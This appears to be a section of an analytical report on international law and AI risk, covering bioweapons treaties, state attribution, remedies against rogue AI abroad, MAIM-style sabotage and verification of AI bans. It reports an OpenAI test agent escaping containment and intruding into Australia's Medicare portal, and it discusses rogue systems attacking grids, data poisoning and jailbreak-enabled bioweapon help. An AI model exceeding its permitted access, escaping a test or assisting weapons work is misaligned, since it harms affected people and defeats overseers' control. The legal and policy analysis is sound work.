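States have much firmer duties where AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bars its members from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, or helping anyone else get them. Each member must also prohibit and prevent this activity on its territory. Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 binds every UN member, including those outside the convention. It bars states from supporting non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires states to pass and enforce laws against anyone who makes, acquires or uses such weapons. Those laws must also cover accomplices and people who assist or pay for the work.

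Neither text mentions AI. A company that knowingly helped a terrorist design a virus would clearly be assisting, but one whose chatbot gave the same help after a jailbreak might not be, depending on what each country's law requires prosecutors to prove about intention. In July 2025 the campaign group PauseAI asked Australia's federal police to investigate whether OpenAI had breached one such law, the Crimes (Biological Weapons) Act, according to Information Age's *Is the new ChatGPT agent really a weapons risk*. The complaint concerned a risk rather than a weapon that anyone had made. OpenAI had just released ChatGPT agent, the first of its products that it rated as having high capability in biology and chemistry.

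Resolution 1540 also requires export controls on materials, equipment and technology that could help produce these weapons, if a treaty or a national control list covers them. A government could apply these controls to the weights of a model with dangerous biological capabilities, but it would first have to add the weights to its list, as the United States briefly did in 2025.

### The Medicare intrusion as a test case

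**Was it an American act?** OpenAI is not an organ of the United States, and an agent looking up medical spending was not exercising governmental authority. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* notes that nobody has suggested the American government or OpenAI ordered the intrusion. No American official has adopted it as the country's own act. So none of the four grounds for attribution applies, and OpenAI's sales to the American government do not change that.

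The same essay points out that Australia would have assumed a deliberate political act if the agent had belonged to a Russian or Chinese company. That suspicion would be natural, but the legal test is the same for every country. The company's nationality would not be enough, and Australia would need evidence that the foreign government had instructed, directed or controlled the company.

**Did it breach Australia's sovereignty?** Only a state can breach this rule, so the answer is no if this was not an act of the United States. Whether the same act by an American spy agency would have been a breach still matters, because the due diligence duty usually covers private acts that would be unlawful if a state committed them. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, divides governments into three camps on this point.

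France and the African Union, which has 55 members, hold that any unauthorised access by a state to computers in another country is unlawful. Under that view, the intrusion would have been a breach as soon as the agent got past the portal's access controls. For a breach, most Western governments and the *Tallinn Manual* require physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with a function that only governments perform. The agent read files and left one small test file on a server, and the portal kept working, so the intrusion probably did not cross that threshold. Running public health insurance may be a governmental function, but reading its statistics hardly interferes with it.

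Britain does not accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule in cyberspace. It relies on the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs, but the Medicare agent did not try to force Australia to do anything. The United States has avoided a clear position. Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the French and African view, though he accepts that the number of governments holding a view does not settle the question.

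What due diligence required of the United States before the intrusion depends on what its government knew. On 12 June, six days before the intrusion, it had cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models because of the models' hacking ability, so it knew that frontier models could break into computers. But it was worried about people who might misuse them. OpenAI had seen warning signs in May, but a company's knowledge is not automatically attributed to its government, and the first public report of a break-in by OpenAI's agents came a month after the Medicare intrusion. A claim that the government knowingly allowed the intrusion would probably fail.

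Australia could borrow a stricter standard from environmental law. In 2010 the ICJ held that a state must assess a planned industrial project that might cause significant harm across a border. If a similar duty applied to AI, the United States would have had to make developers assess in advance whether a test might escape containment. This duty is a sensible model for a future rule, but no international court has applied it to software. An intrusion with such minor effects would also be a poor case for extending it.

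**What did the law require after the intrusion?** The American government's duty would have begun when the government itself, not OpenAI, found out about the intrusion, and nothing published shows that it knew before Australia did. If it had known, the Corfu Channel judgment would support a duty to warn, though less strongly than in 1946, because the mines in the channel still endangered passing ships, while the agent had finished its work in June. The government could have sent a warning directly to the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, which, TechRadar reports, did not hear about the intrusion until 15 September.

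The United States now knows that an American company's agents have entered Australian government systems. If it did nothing and a similar intrusion caused serious damage, Australia would have a much stronger case against the United States. For now, Australia's complaint is mainly against the company. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive and is also investigating why its own systems missed the intrusion.

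### What can a state do about a rogue system abroad?

Suppose a rogue AI system on rented servers in Chile keeps attacking Norway's power grid. Norway could ask Chile to switch the servers off, and it could cut its own network connections to them. It could also use retorsion, which means unfriendly acts that are always lawful, such as expelling diplomats. It is harder to say whether Norway could lawfully break into the Chilean servers and stop the system itself.

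**Consent** would solve the problem most easily. Under Article 20, Norway does not wrong Chile by doing something Chile has validly agreed to, if Norway stays within the agreed limits. Permission to shut down 40 servers would not include permission to copy other customers' files. The consent must come from someone who can speak for the Chilean state, so an invitation from the data centre's owner would not be enough.

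**Countermeasures** let a state temporarily break an obligation to another state that has wronged it. The aim must be to make the other state meet its obligations again, not to punish it. The response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and it can never involve force. The wronged state must normally first demand compliance, announce what it will do and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights.

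Norway would need to show that Chile had broken international law, so the disagreement over due diligence matters here. If Chile knew about the attacks and refused to act, Norway could claim a breach, but Chile could answer that due diligence is not a binding duty in cyberspace. If Chile was trying its best to stop the attacks, there would be no breach, and Norway could not take countermeasures. Disconnecting the system would be easier to justify than deleting the only copy of its weights, because Norway could reverse the disconnection. If Norway wrongly blamed Chile, its own operation would be unlawful.

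**Necessity** suits a rogue system better because it requires no wrongdoing by the host. Article 25 allows a state to break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously damage an essential interest of the host state, and the state that relies on necessity must not have contributed to the danger. An imminent winter blackout in Norway could qualify, but a system that might become dangerous next year could not. Norway's plea would also fail if the same servers ran Chile's hospitals, or if a Norwegian agency had let the system escape. Even if the plea succeeded, Norway might still have to pay for the damage.

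**Self-defence** is the only one of these grounds that can justify force without the host's consent. Article 51 of the UN Charter requires an armed attack, and the response must be necessary and proportionate. A cyberattack that killed many people might be an armed attack, but copying files would not be. Here no state would have attacked Norway. The United States and some other governments think a victim can use force against a non-state attacker if the host is unwilling or unable to stop it, but many states reject this. The doctrine also developed in response to attacks by armed groups, not malfunctioning software.

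| Ground | Must the host have broken the law? | Can it justify force? | Main obstacle with a rogue system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | No | Yes, within the limits of the consent | The host may refuse or answer too slowly |
| Countermeasures | Yes | No | The host may have done nothing wrong |
| Necessity | No | Almost certainly not | The peril must be grave and imminent, and no other remedy can exist |
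| Self-defence | Disputed | Yes | There must be an armed attack |

The Corfu Channel case also shows the legal risk of self-help. After the explosions, Britain swept the mines from Albanian waters without permission and argued that it needed them as evidence. The court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania was responsible for the explosions. A state that broke into a foreign data centre to find out whose agent had attacked it would face a similar objection, at least from governments that treat all such access as unlawful.

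The Security Council could authorise action, including force, against a rogue system anywhere. Any of its five permanent members can veto such a resolution, including the United States and China, where the leading developers are.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, argue that a state racing to build superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival whether it kept control of the system or lost it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project without waiting for permission, and the expectation of sabotage would deter every state from starting such a project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between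 the leading AI powers.

Their escalation ladder begins with spying on developers. It then moves to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often, and then to open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them. The last two steps are physical attacks on those sites, which they think are probably unnecessary, and broader hostilities. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to explain the ladder to each other, put large data centres far from cities and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services.

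International law gives this plan little support. Training a powerful model is not in itself an armed attack or a breach of another state's rights. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen made this point about Chinese AI research in a post for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, based on a chapter published in 2024, and concluded that the United States could not claim self-defence against it and in most cases could not use countermeasures either. Necessity would also be difficult to invoke, because a state racing to build the same technology would have helped create the danger.

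Corn and Jensen nevertheless think some sabotage may be lawful without any special justification, because no rule bans sabotage as such. Their main example is data poisoning, or corrupting the data a rival uses to train its models. They think it would rarely amount to force but could be unlawful intervention if its purpose was to dictate the rival's choices. This is a problem for MAIM because it relies on deterrence, which requires the rival to know about the threat and change its plans in response. Secret sabotage that merely slows a project may not be coercive, but it doesn't deter the rival. A threat intended to change the rival's plans looks much more like coercion.

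A missile strike on a data centre would be a use of force, and there would normally be no prior armed attack to justify it as self-defence. The UN Charter also bans threats of unlawful force, so a government could break the law just by announcing that it would bomb a rival's data centres.

The same legal gaps leave American companies exposed. Kurosaki points out that the United States has kept its position on sovereignty vague partly to leave room for its own spying, so it has no clear basis for calling the theft of an American model's weights illegal. Stealing weights leaves the original model working normally, and poisoned training data may go unnoticed for years. In one study he describes, researchers showed that an attacker could have poisoned part of the training data for major AI models for as little as $60. The French and African view would make both intrusions illegal at once, but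 it would also outlaw much American espionage.

Other critics doubt that the strategy would work even if it were lawful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI-assisted surveillance may make covert sabotage infeasible. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a sabotage regime would probably be safer than an arms race, but warns that states could still build advanced systems that act against human wishes. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, the plan assumes that rivals can detect dangerous progress and interrupt it before anyone builds AI smarter than humans. That is a large assumption, because much of the progress may come from software improvements that are not visible from outside the company.

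*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues, in reply to critics, that no capable state would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into lasting dominance, so the practical choice is between organised deterrence and improvised sabotage. This is a good argument for discussing limits in advance, but it does not show that the deterrence would be stable. The US government also does not seem ready to run such a policy. *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 research agenda, found that no American office was responsible for extending deterrence to AI-specific threats, and listed the legal powers for responding to them among the topics researchers still had to map.

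### What governments have agreed

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed that day, but a signature alone does not bind a state to a treaty. The convention requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. They do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It might therefore cover a test agent that escaped and read people's medical records, for example.

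The EU AI Act, which is already law, has a narrower exclusion for AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. A model that an army builds only to choose targets is therefore exempt, but a general model that both hospitals and armies buy is still covered. These exclusions leave out some of the systems that could do the most harm abroad. The ordinary rules of state responsibility do cover those systems, and an army's conduct is easy to attribute to its state.

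Most other agreements on AI safety are political declarations. In February 2025, about 60 signatories, including China, France and India, endorsed a statement in Paris calling for safe and trustworthy AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign, as TRT World's *US puts Europe, China on notice over excessive AI regulation* reported. The UN launched a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that September and sought 40 experts for a scientific panel, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*. The panel can assess risks and the dialogue provides a place to discuss them, but neither can impose rules.

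The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the first six governments to sign. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the first signatories. The US treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, but their countries did not sign that day.

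ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the promises. Developers promised to disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate their models, and build ways to interrupt those models. The signatories will publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public collection and improve warnings about serious incidents. Governments also promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including across borders. The Medicare case exposed this gap, but the promise does not itself assign responsibility. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

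Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He also argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles to access markets (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). This would give the promises force, because few developers could afford to lose the European market, but it would require new law.

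UN Secretary-General António Guterres, speaking by video to a summit in Barbados on 23 November, asked governments to begin talks on a shared framework for managing AI risks. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that he wants it in place by next year, with independent oversight. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) describes a fairly modest plan, with common terms, comparable tests and shared lessons from serious incidents, but no single set of rules for every country. The request is not binding, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

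An agreement that left out the United States or China would miss most of the leading developers. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is not a treaty and does not cover conventional forces or civilian AI agents. It may be too narrow, as the Lowy Institute essay illustrates by describing how, in September 2026, American forces were preparing to intercept a Chinese ship they believed was carrying nuclear weapon parts, until officials found that a chatbot had invented the intelligence. A hotline for incidents caused by AI would cost little to add, and neither side would have to reveal its models to use it.

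### Proposals for a ban, and the problem of checking

Some campaigners want a treaty that forbids superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 300 experts and 90 organisations had signed another appeal, which asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, according to Just Security. With less than a month left, governments had not reached such an agreement.

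Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI went much further in a 2023 article in Time magazine, which *Refining MAIM* quotes. He called for countries to join a moratorium on frontier AI and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" in a country that had not joined. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so the members could not use one to give themselves a right to bomb a non-member. They could lawfully do so only in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval.

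Even a lawful ban would need a way to detect violations. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining it. Chemical weapons inspectors can test samples and visit factories, but AI leaves less physical evidence. The same chips can train a medical model or a dangerous one, and anyone with the finished weights can copy them in minutes. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a moratorium without verification to fail, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and so would continue too.

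The large number of chips needed for training gives inspectors something to count. Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and that one advanced chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A site with 100,000 such chips could finish the run in 29 days, while one with 10,000 would need 290. Satellites and power bills can reveal the larger site, but not what its chips are doing. A cheat could also split the work among several smaller sites, though this makes training harder to coordinate. If researchers found a method that needed half as much computing, a developer could build an equally capable model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and stay within the limit.

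Inspectors would therefore need to see what runs on the chips, and no government wants a rival's inspectors reading its military code or a company's trade secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest sending an AI system to inspect the code on site and report only whether the facility complies. They call the idea speculative. Both governments would have to trust the system, and either might suspect the other of tampering with it.

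*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building treaty obligations into the AI agents that states use, so that the agents would refuse orders that would violate a treaty. If this worked, a state could make a promise that its own officials would find hard to break. Its rivals would still have to confirm that it used only these agents and that nobody had retrained them.
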